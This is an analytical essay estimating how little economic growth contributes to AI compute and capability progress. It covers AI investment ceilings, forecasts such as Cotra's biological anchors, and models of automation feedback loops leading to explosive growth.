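If AI companies double their training budgets while better chips and algorithms multiply what each dollar buys by eight, effective compute rises sixteenfold. The larger budget alone would add 100% and the better technology alone 700%, but together they add 1,500%, so nearly half of the increase can't be attributed to either one alone. Counting doublings avoids this problem because doublings add up. The budget doubles once and the technology three times, so the budget accounts for one of four doublings, or a quarter of the progress.

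Logarithms do the same job for factors that aren't whole doublings, because they turn multiplication into addition:

ln(2 × 8) = ln 2 + ln 8

When growth is small, the natural logarithm of the growth factor is close to the growth rate, so 3% growth gives ln 1.03, or about 0.03. A tripling gives ln 3, or about 1.10.

AI capability also seems to depend on compute in this proportional way. Whitfill and colleagues tested this using the "time horizon", the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. They compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. Each doubling of training compute lengthened the time horizon by about the same percentage, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. One common slope explained 91% of the variation within the families.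 The gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models, and the test covered only two families, so the researchers don't treat the result as decisive.

### The four drivers

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. They also cite one that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Taking 4.5 for compute:

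log growth of effective compute = ln 4.5 + ln 3 = 1.50 + 1.10 = 2.60

If output grows 3% and companies spend a constant share of it on training, their budgets also grow 3%, which contributes 0.03 of the 2.60 total, or about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a much higher estimate of algorithmic progress, a tenfold improvement each year. That raises the total to about 3.8 and lowers the share from economic growth to 0.8%.

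Training compute can grow because economic output grows, because companies spend a larger share of that output on training, or because each dollar buys more compute. *Trends in AI* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, provides estimates that can be used to separate these causes. The cost of training a leading language model has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate is 5-fold a year since 2020, which is close, although the figures cover different periods.

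| Driver | Growth per year | Log growth | Share of progress if algorithms improve 3 times a year | Share if they improve 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 0.03 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Share of output spent on training | 3.4 times | 1.22 | 44% | 31% |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 0.40 | 15% | 10% |
| Algorithms | 3 or 10 times | 1.10 or 2.30 | 40% | 58% |

The rising share of output contributes about 40 times as much as output growth does, although it can't keep rising at this rate indefinitely.

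Uncertainty about how fast compute is growing makes little difference to this result. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute is 4 to 6 times a year. With algorithms improving 3 times a year, economic growth's share is 1.2% at the low end and 1.0% at the high end. Developers have disclosed little about their models' training compute since 2024, so the true range may be wider. Chip performance per dollar has also improved unevenly. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

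Algorithmic progress is the least certain driver, partly because researchers measure different things. The estimate of 3 times a year covers pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, while the estimate of 10 times covers the whole process. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

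The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests, allows a rough check of the growth rates in the table. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points on the index when the logarithm of its training compute rises by one. If better algorithms have the same effect, the growth rates imply a gain of about 18 points a year with the lower estimate of algorithmic progress and 26 with the higher one. The leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, which favours the lower estimate, although the 6.5-point figure is rough. By this measure, 3% economic growth adds about 0.2 points a year.

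### Credit for better algorithms

Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so better algorithms depend partly on budgets, which the table doesn't account for. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of compute for experiments. Economic growth should then account for the same share of algorithmic progress as of compute growth. That share is 0.03 ÷ 1.50, or about 2%, whether algorithms improve by a factor of 3 or 10 a year.

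Larger budgets may also have paid for some of the improvement in chips. If they caused all of that improvement and all algorithmic progress, economic growth's share would be 0.03 ÷ 1.25, or 2.4%. That is the highest share consistent with these growth rates if economic growth affects AI only by making budgets larger in proportion to output.

Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite another study by Gundlach and others, which found that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. Many of these improvements would have been worth much less without larger budgets. This is another reason to attribute some algorithmic progress to spending, which makes 2% at least as plausible as 1%.

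### Spending on data centres

Training runs are only one part of AI spending. Companies also build data centres to run experiments and serve customers, and these appear in their capital spending. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. That figure is in current dollars, so the right comparison is with output in current dollars, which grows about 5% a year:

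ln 1.05 ÷ ln 1.77 = 0.049 ÷ 0.571 ≈ 9%

About two of those five percentage points are inflation. Removing inflation from both spending and output reduces the share to about 5%.

This is still several times the 1% for effective compute, because capital spending leaves out the gains from better chips and algorithms and has grown more slowly than the cost of the largest training runs.

The plans have changed little since then. The four companies' guidance at the end of October totaled $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts their third-quarter spending at $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. On that comparison, 5% growth in output accounts for 8% of the increase. Fitzgerald's figure for the quarter is slightly higher, at over $210 billion, at least partly because it includes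 Amazon's finance leases.

Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the quarter by Fitzgerald's count, but only $51.1 billion was for its cloud business, which also hosts ordinary websites and databases. The rest includes spending on warehouses. Google spent the vast majority of its $51.4 billion on computing infrastructure. About 65% of that infrastructure spending went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres, some of which should last for decades.

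If spending on other things grew slowly, AI spending must have grown faster than the total. For example, if the four companies spent $100 billion on things other than AI in both years, their AI spending roughly doubled in 2026, and economic growth would account for 7% of the increase instead of 9%.

The total also leaves out other large buyers. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's summary of a *Financial Times* report, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

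Chip sales give a more direct measure of AI investment. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Since a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, spending on chips must have grown about 68% a year, close to the growth in capital spending. Economic growth accounts for about 3% of the increase in new computing power.

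Training compute has grown twice as fast as this because developers used more of the available chips for their largest training runs and let those runs last longer. Raw computing power may understate what the new chips can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

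### Revenue and investors' money

An AI company's budget can grow many times faster than the economy. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year. OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year in October, and the company expected $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to a source in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

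Revenue can also grow much faster than the resources a company puts into AI. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it was a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was 4.3 times as high. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff in September was about 2.7 times as large as a year earlier.

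The four big technology companies are growing more slowly and have increased investment mainly by spending more of the money they already make. A Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), compares their capital spending with the cash their businesses generated.

| First nine months of the year | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $401.7 billion | $498 billion | 24% |
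| Capital spending | $257.4 billion | $496.7 billion | 93% |
| Share of cash spent | 64% | nearly 100% | 56% |

In logarithms, the growth in cash accounts for a third of the increase in capital spending, and the larger share of cash spent on capital accounts for the other two-thirds. A company's own growth therefore explains much more of the increase in its budget than the wider economy's 5% growth, which explains only about 7%.

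Companies can also spend more than they earn by raising money from investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and also sold $26 billion of shares to seven technology companies at the same time. It expected to receive about $104.8 billion from the two sales, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). That is more than three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of the shares, and some of that money may return to them when Anthropic buys chips and cloud services. Alphabet also plans to raise $85 billion and Meta plans to raise $95 billion, according to Business Standard.

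Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. Those expectations can change much faster than economic output. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. About a month later, after a company briefing and a fall in technology shares, they were discussing valuations of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers.

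For society as a whole, most of this money is a transfer. Customers who buy AI services have less to spend on other things, and investors who buy AI shares have less to put into other companies. In the identity *a* = *sY*/*c*, the transfer raises the investment share *s* rather than output *Y*, although some of the revenue reflects extra output that AI made possible.

### If AI budgets had been half as large

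Another way to judge the effect of money is to ask how much later today's AI would have arrived with less of it. Suppose that AI developers had always had half the budget but that budgets, chips and algorithms had improved at the same rates. At every date, developers would have had half the compute. The delay before they reached any given level of effective compute would be:

delay = ln 2 ÷ log growth of effective compute = 0.69 ÷ 2.60 ≈ 0.27 years

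That is a delay of about three months. If the smaller budgets also made algorithms half as good at every date, effective compute would be a quarter of its actual level, and the delay would be about six months.

| Improvement in algorithms | Delay if algorithms are unaffected | Delay if algorithms are also half as good |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 3.2 months | 6.4 months |
| 10 times a year | 2.2 months | 4.4 months |

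In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving developers' budgets would delay AI progress by about 5.5 months, the time training compute takes to double when it grows 4.5-fold a year. Developers would carry out every experiment and training run that much later than they actually did. Algorithms in the model depend only on those experiments, so they would also arrive 5.5 months later.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms already exist but need more compute before they are useful. In that case, halving compute would cut effective compute to a quarter. A delay of around six months seems more realistic than three, because budgets probably affect algorithms in at least one of these ways.

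Halving economic output would undo about 23 years of growth at 3% a year. It would delay AI by only three to six months if developers spent the same share of the smaller output. A year without economic growth would delay AI by about four days, or eight if it slowed algorithmic progress equally.

These delays are short mainly because effective compute is growing so fast. If it only doubled each year, halving the budget would delay progress by one year, or two years if algorithms were also half as good. The calculation assumes that the smaller budgets grow as fast as the actual ones did. If they grew more slowly, the delay would lengthen every year.

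### Growth over decades

Economic growth matters more over longer periods because it compounds. At 3% a year, output rises more than fourfold in 50 years and about nineteenfold in a century. The other drivers have also been slower at times in the past. If chip performance doubled every two years and spending on computing grew only as fast as output, economic growth would account for about 8% of the growth in computing power.

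The half-budget calculation becomes misleading for very large differences in wealth. The US economy in 1950 was about a ninth of its current size. If AI budgets had always been smaller by the same factor, the formula would give a delay of only 10 months, or 20 if algorithms were set back equally. But AI would probably be much further behind than that if the economy had stayed at its 1950 size.

The formula assumes that developers could still buy the same chips at the same prices. But chip companies can recover their enormous one-off costs only in a very large market. For decades, most of that market was people and businesses buying computers, phones and video games, and the graphics chips that developers later used for AI were made for games. A much poorer world might have had too few customers to support a chip industry at all.

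Past growth may also have made it easier to raise the share of output that goes to AI. A society that needs most of its workers to grow food can't quickly move hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Some of the 44% that the table attributes to the rising share may therefore depend on earlier growth, but the yearly growth rates aren't enough to calculate how much.

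## What follows when AI spending can no longer outgrow the economy

AI spending can grow faster than the economy only while its share of output is rising. That share can't exceed 100%, and it will probably stop rising well below that, because people also want food, houses and hospitals. Once it stops, AI budgets can grow only as fast as output, so economic growth, which now makes little difference to AI, would be the only thing increasing them.

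### How long the share can keep rising

The time left depends on how far the share is from its ceiling and how much faster spending grows than output:

years until the ceiling = ln(ceiling ÷ current share) ÷ (log growth of spending − log growth of output)

The capital spending that the four big technology companies plan for 2026 equals a little over 2% of US output. Suppose the ceiling is 10%, spending continues to grow 77% a year, and output in current dollars grows 5% a year. The share then goes from 2% to 10% in about three years:

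ln(10 ÷ 2) ÷ (ln 1.77 − ln 1.05) = 1.61 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 3.1 years

Nobody knows where the ceiling is, but with spending growing this fast, it makes surprisingly little difference.

| Ceiling (share of US output) | Years to reach it from 2% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 3.1 |
| 20% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 6.2 |
| 100% | 7.5 |

AI companies sell their services and raise money worldwide, so world output may be a better comparison than US output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so using the world figure would give AI spending about four times as much room to grow, but this would add less than three years to each row.

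Slower growth in spending would delay the ceiling by more. If spending grew 30% a year, the share would take about seven and a half years to reach 10%. Such a slowdown may be close, because the four companies already spend nearly all the cash their businesses generate. That cash grew 24% in a year. If it kept growing at that rate and they relied on it alone, their spending could grow no faster, and the share would take almost ten years to reach 10%. To keep increasing their spending by 77% a year, they have to borrow or sell shares.

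### Growth after the ceiling

If AI spending stays a constant share of output, compute grows through growth in output and gains in performance per dollar. If output grows 3% a year after inflation and chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, compute grows by a factor of 1.03 × 1.49, or about 53% a year. By comparison, the compute used to train leading models has recently grown about fivefold a year.

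The table uses the same logarithms as the earlier breakdown of AI progress, with algorithms improving threefold a year at first. The last column assumes that algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of compute.

| Log growth per year | Share still rising | Share constant, algorithms unaffected | Share constant, algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
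| Share of output | 1.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Algorithms | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Total | 2.75 | 1.53 | 0.72 |
| Effective compute multiplies by | about 16 | about 4.6 | about 2 |

AI progress would therefore slow by between two-fifths and three-quarters. Economic growth would still account for only about 7% of the growth in compute, because better chips would supply the rest. If chips also stopped improving, compute would grow just 3% a year, and the simple argument that a richer society can afford more automation would explain all of that growth.

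The size of the economy would also matter more than it does now. While compute grows 4.5-fold a year, halving AI budgets sets it back about five and a half months. If compute grew 53% a year, the same cut would set it back about 19 months.

### An early forecast with a cap

Ajeya Cotra included this limit in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She estimated how much compute it might take to train an AI system that would transform the economy, partly by comparing the system with the human brain's computation. She then asked when a developer could afford that compute.

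*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* describes Ajeya Cotra's assumptions about spending. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost would double every two years until 2040, reaching about $180 billion. The cost would then grow more slowly until a single run took 1% of the output of the largest national economy. After that, it would grow with that economy, at about 3% a year. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon programme served as guides to how much a country might spend.

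Her forecast for the first few years was roughly right. She expected the largest training run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million a year later. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 cost $50 million in 2022. Both figures are below her forecast, but she was also counting unreleased models, which she thought might cost two to eight times as much as public ones.

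Other forecasters were much further off. In 2022, according to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the institute asked 169 people, about half of them forecasters with strong records, to predict some of the same quantities. Training GPT-4 in 2022 had already cost more than they expected the largest training run to cost in 2024. Using their forecasts for spending, hardware and algorithms in Cotra's model moves its median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090, and the spending forecasts make the biggest difference.

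Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, also finds that Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute. Her large error was expecting algorithms to improve about 30% a year, when they improved about 200%.

Cotra's forecast for spending after 2025 now also looks too slow. Doubling every two years means growing 41% a year, but the cost of training a leading language model has been growing 3.5-fold a year. If a run cost $1 billion in 2025 and that pace continued, a single run would cost 1% of US output in about 2030, more than a decade earlier than she forecast. Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of compute, made a similar extrapolation and warned that the hardware for one training run could in theory cost more than US GDP by the mid-2030s (Fortune, 2024). He didn't expect this to happen, and said that a model would have to be very capable to justify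 spending even 1% of GDP.

A cap of 1% of US output on one training run would also allow much higher total spending. OpenAI is estimated to have used about a tenth of its 2024 research compute for final training runs. If a developer kept that ratio and spent 1% of US output on final runs, its research compute would cost 10% of US output, not counting the compute needed to serve customers. Total spending would probably reach a limit before a single run cost 1% of output, so the cost of individual runs should start to grow more slowly before 2030.

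### Past investment booms

Earlier projects give some idea of how much a society will spend on one technology. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, and NASA took about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*. AI investment has already passed both shares.

Economic historians commonly put British railway investment at around 6% or 7% of national income in 1847, the peak of the boom, after which it fell sharply. A 10% ceiling for AI spending would be higher than that peak, and spending would have to stay there for years. If AI spending instead levelled off at the railway share, the rise from 2% would take a little over two years at the current pace.

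Epoch AI also calculates that if the US government spent 0.8% of GDP on AI chips each year for three years, or about $244 billion a year, it could carry out a training run thousands of times larger than GPT-4's, about two years ahead of the trend. A large one-time increase in the share of GDP spent on AI thus brings progress forward by a couple of years, but progress doesn't stay faster afterwards.

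Some countries plan to commit much larger shares of GDP than the United States did to Apollo. Fortune (2026), citing the credit-rating agency Moody's, reports that China's state grid companies plan an expansion for AI and data centres worth 4% of the country's GDP. A $20 billion project in Qatar equals 9% of GDP. South Korea's new sovereign wealth fund, which invests mostly in technology, plans to deploy 5.7% of GDP over five years, although AI spending there is currently only 0.4% of GDP. These figures are totals for whole programmes, so they aren't comparable with a yearly share of 10%. Moody's also warns that such projects, which rely on debt, could endanger public finances. Lenders may therefore limit AI spending before taxpayers or shareholders do.

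We can't infer a firm ceiling on AI investment from past booms, because the right amount to invest depends on the return. If AI investment stayed at 10% of output, AI would eventually have to produce more than 10% of output to be worthwhile. Labour receives roughly 60% of output, so AI could earn that much by replacing a sixth of paid work, or by making people more productive by a similar amount. That would be difficult for current systems but could well be possible for later ones.

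### The best share in DICE-AI

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, calculate how much the world should invest in AI under different assumptions about its benefits. They add AI to DICE, a widely used model of the world economy and the climate. An imaginary planner divides output among consumption, ordinary investment and AI so as to make people as well off as possible over the long run.

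In the DICE-AI model, AI helps the economy in two ways. It speeds up innovation, although each further improvement takes more AI because ideas get harder to find. It also automates tasks, which increases capital's share of income. The first effect lowers the best investment share over time and the second raises it as automation spreads, so the best share falls at first and rises later.

In one of the researchers' two scenarios, AI has about as much effect on growth as computers and the internet did, and income per person grows about 2.1% a year. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% in 2100. Without AI, growth would be 1.8% by then.

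| Best AI investment share in 2100 | Weak climate policy | Warming limited to 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| AI like computers and the internet | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| AI like an industrial revolution | 5.1% | 12.7% |

Stricter climate policy raises the best share, even though AI increases emissions in the model. Climate damage reduces what the economy can produce, which lowers the future return on AI investment. Preventing the damage makes AI a better investment, particularly if AI makes the economy grow fast.

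With weak climate policy and modest benefits from AI, the best share of world output to spend on AI in 2050 is only about 2%. The four companies' planned spending is already about 0.6%. If it keeps growing at this year's pace, it will reach 2% in a little over two years. Either companies are on course to invest too much, or they expect AI to be far more useful than the internet.

Ye and colleagues can't settle which of these is right, because they choose AI's effect on growth before running the model. The planner also considers everyone's welfare, including that of future generations, while companies care about their own profits. The paper's figures are most useful as a rough guide to a sensible ceiling. Even in the industrial-revolution case, that ceiling is around a tenth of output.

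### How slower compute growth would affect AI

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues estimated how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI's time horizon, the length of the software tasks it can complete.

Their model has two parts. A system's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and algorithms improve as developers spend more compute on experiments. If algorithms get harder to improve over time, their growth rate settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. When training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, this gives:

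growth of time horizon = *k* × (1 + *m*) × growth of research compute

Here *k* is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms, and *m* is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that *k* is about 0.45, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for *m* at OpenAI. With these values, doubling compute lengthens the time horizon by 37% through larger training runs alone, and by about 85% once the extra compute has also improved algorithms. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon.

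The researchers estimated *k* from a test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, in which the gains from extra compute levelled off somewhat among the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained the small and large versions of Llama on the same data, which wastes some of the larger model's compute. After a correction for this, a common slope explains 95% of the variation within the families, up from 91%. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons in the test from scores on other tests.

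One forecast of OpenAI's compute uses the company's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that spending will then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate and that compute per dollar will keep improving at its past rate. In this forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

The slowdown has a large effect on long tasks. If past trends continued, AI would succeed at one-month tasks half the time by 2029. With OpenAI's projected compute, it would reach that level in 2033. The delay relative to the trend is seven years for one-month tasks at 80% reliability, but only about two years for one-week tasks at 50%.

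Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months until compute growth halves, and every 14 months after that. A milestone four doublings past that point arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings past it arrives 56 months late. If larger models bring smaller gains, the delays are longer still. In a version of the model that includes this effect, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

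The forecast assumes that AI can't speed up its own research without more compute. The main model leaves out researchers, so a million AI researchers would make no difference unless they also had more chips for experiments. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still slows growth in the time horizon by 45%, instead of 50%. But if AI systems could find better algorithms without many more experiments, progress could continue after compute growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecast would fail in that case. The evidence is too weak to rule this out, since estimates of how easily researchers can replace compute range from not at all to very easily.

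Time horizons have also grown faster than the model's doubling time of seven months, which was based on data for 2019 to 2025 from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at about four months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% reliability. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

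A month of work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. At one doubling every four months, AI would reach one-month tasks in spring 2027. Even at the old rate of one every seven months, it would reach them in spring 2028. Both dates come at or before the start of the slowdown in OpenAI's projections, so most or all of the four-year delay could disappear. The slowdown could still delay longer tasks and higher reliability.

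The faster growth also doesn't fit the model, in which time horizons should grow faster only if compute does. Training compute has grown at about the same rate since 2020. Astral Codex Ten links the change in 2024 to AI systems that use extra compute to reason before they answer, a factor the model leaves out. This may have been a one-time gain, after which progress returns to its old relationship with compute. If it wasn't, slower compute growth could still slow progress, but from a faster pace.

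Recent spending is less useful for testing the forecast. The 77% increase planned for 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown, but OpenAI's projections didn't include one this early. If spending kept rising at 77% a year, the share would reach 10% in about 2029, close to when growth slows in those projections. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also forecast that compute growth would start slowing around then.

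### Power and chips

Growth in compute could slow earlier if developers can't get enough electricity or chips. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so more money can't immediately increase the supply. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho that lengthening lead times will slow the growth of compute.

The International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to more than double their power use by 2030, according to Fortune, which would require upgrades to electricity grids and water systems. Doubling in four years means growing only 19% a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

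The two rates are less inconsistent than they look, because data centres do many things besides AI. Suppose AI uses a fifth of their power today and everything else keeps using the same amount. If total use doubles in four years, AI's use grows sixfold, or 57% a year. For AI computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, chips would need to do about 60% more calculation per unit of electricity each year. If they improve by only 30% a year, AI computing power can at most double each year, unless the grid expands faster than the agency expects.

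Chip shortages would raise prices as well as limit quantities. If chip makers can increase production by 50% a year but AI companies increase their spending by 77%, the price of each chip rises by about 18%. The companies' spending moves closer to its ceiling as a share of output, but part of the extra money goes to chip makers' profits instead of more compute. In the identity *a* = *sY*/*c*, the cost per task *c* rises along with the investment share *s*.

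A lack of power can instead slow the growth of spending, because a company that can't connect a new data centre to the grid may not buy the chips for it. The share then takes longer to reach its ceiling. Compute would grow more slowly even though society could afford more of it, and a richer economy would help only as fast as it could build power lines.

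## How automation can finance further automation

Automation makes an economy more productive, and part of the extra output can pay for more automation, creating a feedback loop. A weak loop adds a little to each gain and then fades, but a strong enough loop would make growth speed up on its own, even if society never raised the share of output it invests.

### What a productivity gain is worth

A weak version of the loop appears in the standard model of economic growth, in which output depends on productivity, labour and capital such as machines and buildings. Suppose productivity rises 1%, so the same workers and machines produce 1% more. If people keep investing the same share of output, they will eventually have 1% more capital. How much that adds depends on capital's share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. At a share of 0.4, 1% more capital raises output by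 another 0.4%. That pays for 0.4% more capital, which adds 0.16%, and the gains keep shrinking until they add up to:

1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

A 1% gain in productivity therefore raises output by 1.67% in the long run. At a capital share of 0.9, the same gain raises it by 10%. At a share of 1, where machines do all the work, each round of investment adds as much as the last, so the total has no limit. A single productivity gain then permanently raises the economy's growth rate, not just its size.

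Automation can move an economy along this scale. If each task receives a fixed share of spending, capital's share rises every time machines take over a task, and later productivity gains become worth more.

Larger gains take longer to arrive. If capital wears out at 5% a year and the economy grows 3%, an economy with a capital share of 0.4 takes about 14 years to get halfway to its new long-run level. With a share of 0.9, it takes nearly 90 years, and after the first 14 years output would have risen by about 2%, out of an eventual 10%.

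### Machines that do research

The loop gets stronger if machines also raise productivity themselves by doing research. The mathematician Irving J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, describe how Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) reduced this to a single relationship:

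yearly improvement in ability = constant × ability^*φ*

If *φ* is below 1, each 1% improvement is harder to achieve than the last, and the growth rate of the machine's ability falls towards zero. If *φ* is above 1, ability becomes infinite at a finite date. If ability grows 3% a year at first, a *φ* of 0.5 means the growth rate halves in about 67 years, while a *φ* of 1.5 means ability becomes infinite in about the same time. *φ* is lower when ideas get harder to find and higher when machines help with their own research.

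Aghion and his co-authors also consider an economy in which machines do only part of the work. Output pays for machines, the machines do some of the research, and the research raises productivity, which raises output again. Suppose research effort has to grow 3% for productivity to grow 1%, the ratio that Jones and Tonetti assume for ideas. A 1% rise in output then leads to a further rise of:

capital's share of research ÷ 3 ÷ (1 − capital's share of production)

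| Capital's share of production and research | Long-run rise in output from a 1% productivity gain, without the research loop | Further rise in output from each 1% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67% | 0.22% |
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3% |

Each round is smaller than the one before if the share is below 0.75 and larger if it is above. Above 0.75, growth keeps accelerating even though people still do part of the work. The calculation assumes that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that Aghion and his co-authors find that growth stays limited if some essential sectors are hard to improve.

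A similar loop may have operated for most of history, with people instead of machines. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that growth in world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, although output per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for the last 150 years. When output rose, populations grew, and more people produced more ideas, which raised output further. The loop stopped once richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because extra output can be used to build more machines even if people don't have more children. Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, which would double output about every two and a half years.

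### The technological loop and the economic loop

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to an economy with several kinds of research. In a technological feedback loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, as when better chips help algorithm researchers. In an economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning it keeps accelerating, if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

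In the basic model, whether growth becomes explosive depends on only three things: labour's share of the economy, how quickly returns diminish in each field of research, and the fraction of tasks AI does in each sector. If AI does the same fraction everywhere, growth becomes explosive once that fraction reaches 13%. At 8%, the economy's steady growth rate has already doubled.

A simplified calculation shows where a figure like 13% can come from and how much the economic loop adds. It assumes that the supply of AI labour equals algorithm quality times chip quality times the money invested in chips. It then assumes that every sector gets 1% more work done, whether that work is research or production.

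Algorithms improve by about 1% if their quality rises in proportion to research effort. Chips improve by about 5%, because under Moore's Law they have improved roughly 35% a year while the number of researchers grew about 7% a year. Output rises by 1% from the extra production work and by another 0.56% from research outside computing, which makes 1.56% more money available for chips.

| What improves | Extra AI labour if every sector gets 1% more work done |
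|---|---|
| Algorithms | 1.0% |
| Chips | 5.0% |
| Money for chips | 1.6% |
| Total | 7.6% |

If AI does 10% of the work everywhere, 1% more AI labour gets 0.1% more work done, which produces 0.76% more AI labour, so the gains shrink each time round. If AI does a little over 13% of the work, 1% more AI labour produces a further 1%, and growth becomes explosive. Without the economic loop, 1% more work would produce 6% more AI labour instead of 7.6%, and the threshold would be about 17%. The economic loop lowers the threshold by three or four percentage points, much less than better chips do. If algorithms and chips both stopped improving, only the economic loop would be left, and AI would have to do about 64% of all work before growth became explosive.

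The close match with the published 13% is partly luck, because Davidson and colleagues use somewhat different weights. They find that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in producing final goods. In the simplified version, it does five times as much.

The paper's best-known result is a simulation based on recent trends in AI. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. With the simplified weights, software research contributes 1.0 to the strength of the loops, chip research 0.25 and the economic loop 0.08. The total is 1.33, and growth is explosive when the total is above 1. Software research alone reaches that threshold, so a small amount of automation elsewhere is enough to exceed it.

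The economic loop therefore supplies only about 6% of the total in this case. The result depends much more on the return to software research, which is hard to measure. If that return were 0.6 instead of 1.0, the total would be 0.93 and growth wouldn't be explosive. Davidson and colleagues also warn that output could take many decades to reach a singularity if the loops are only slightly above the threshold, and that the 13% and six-year figures both leave out bottlenecks.

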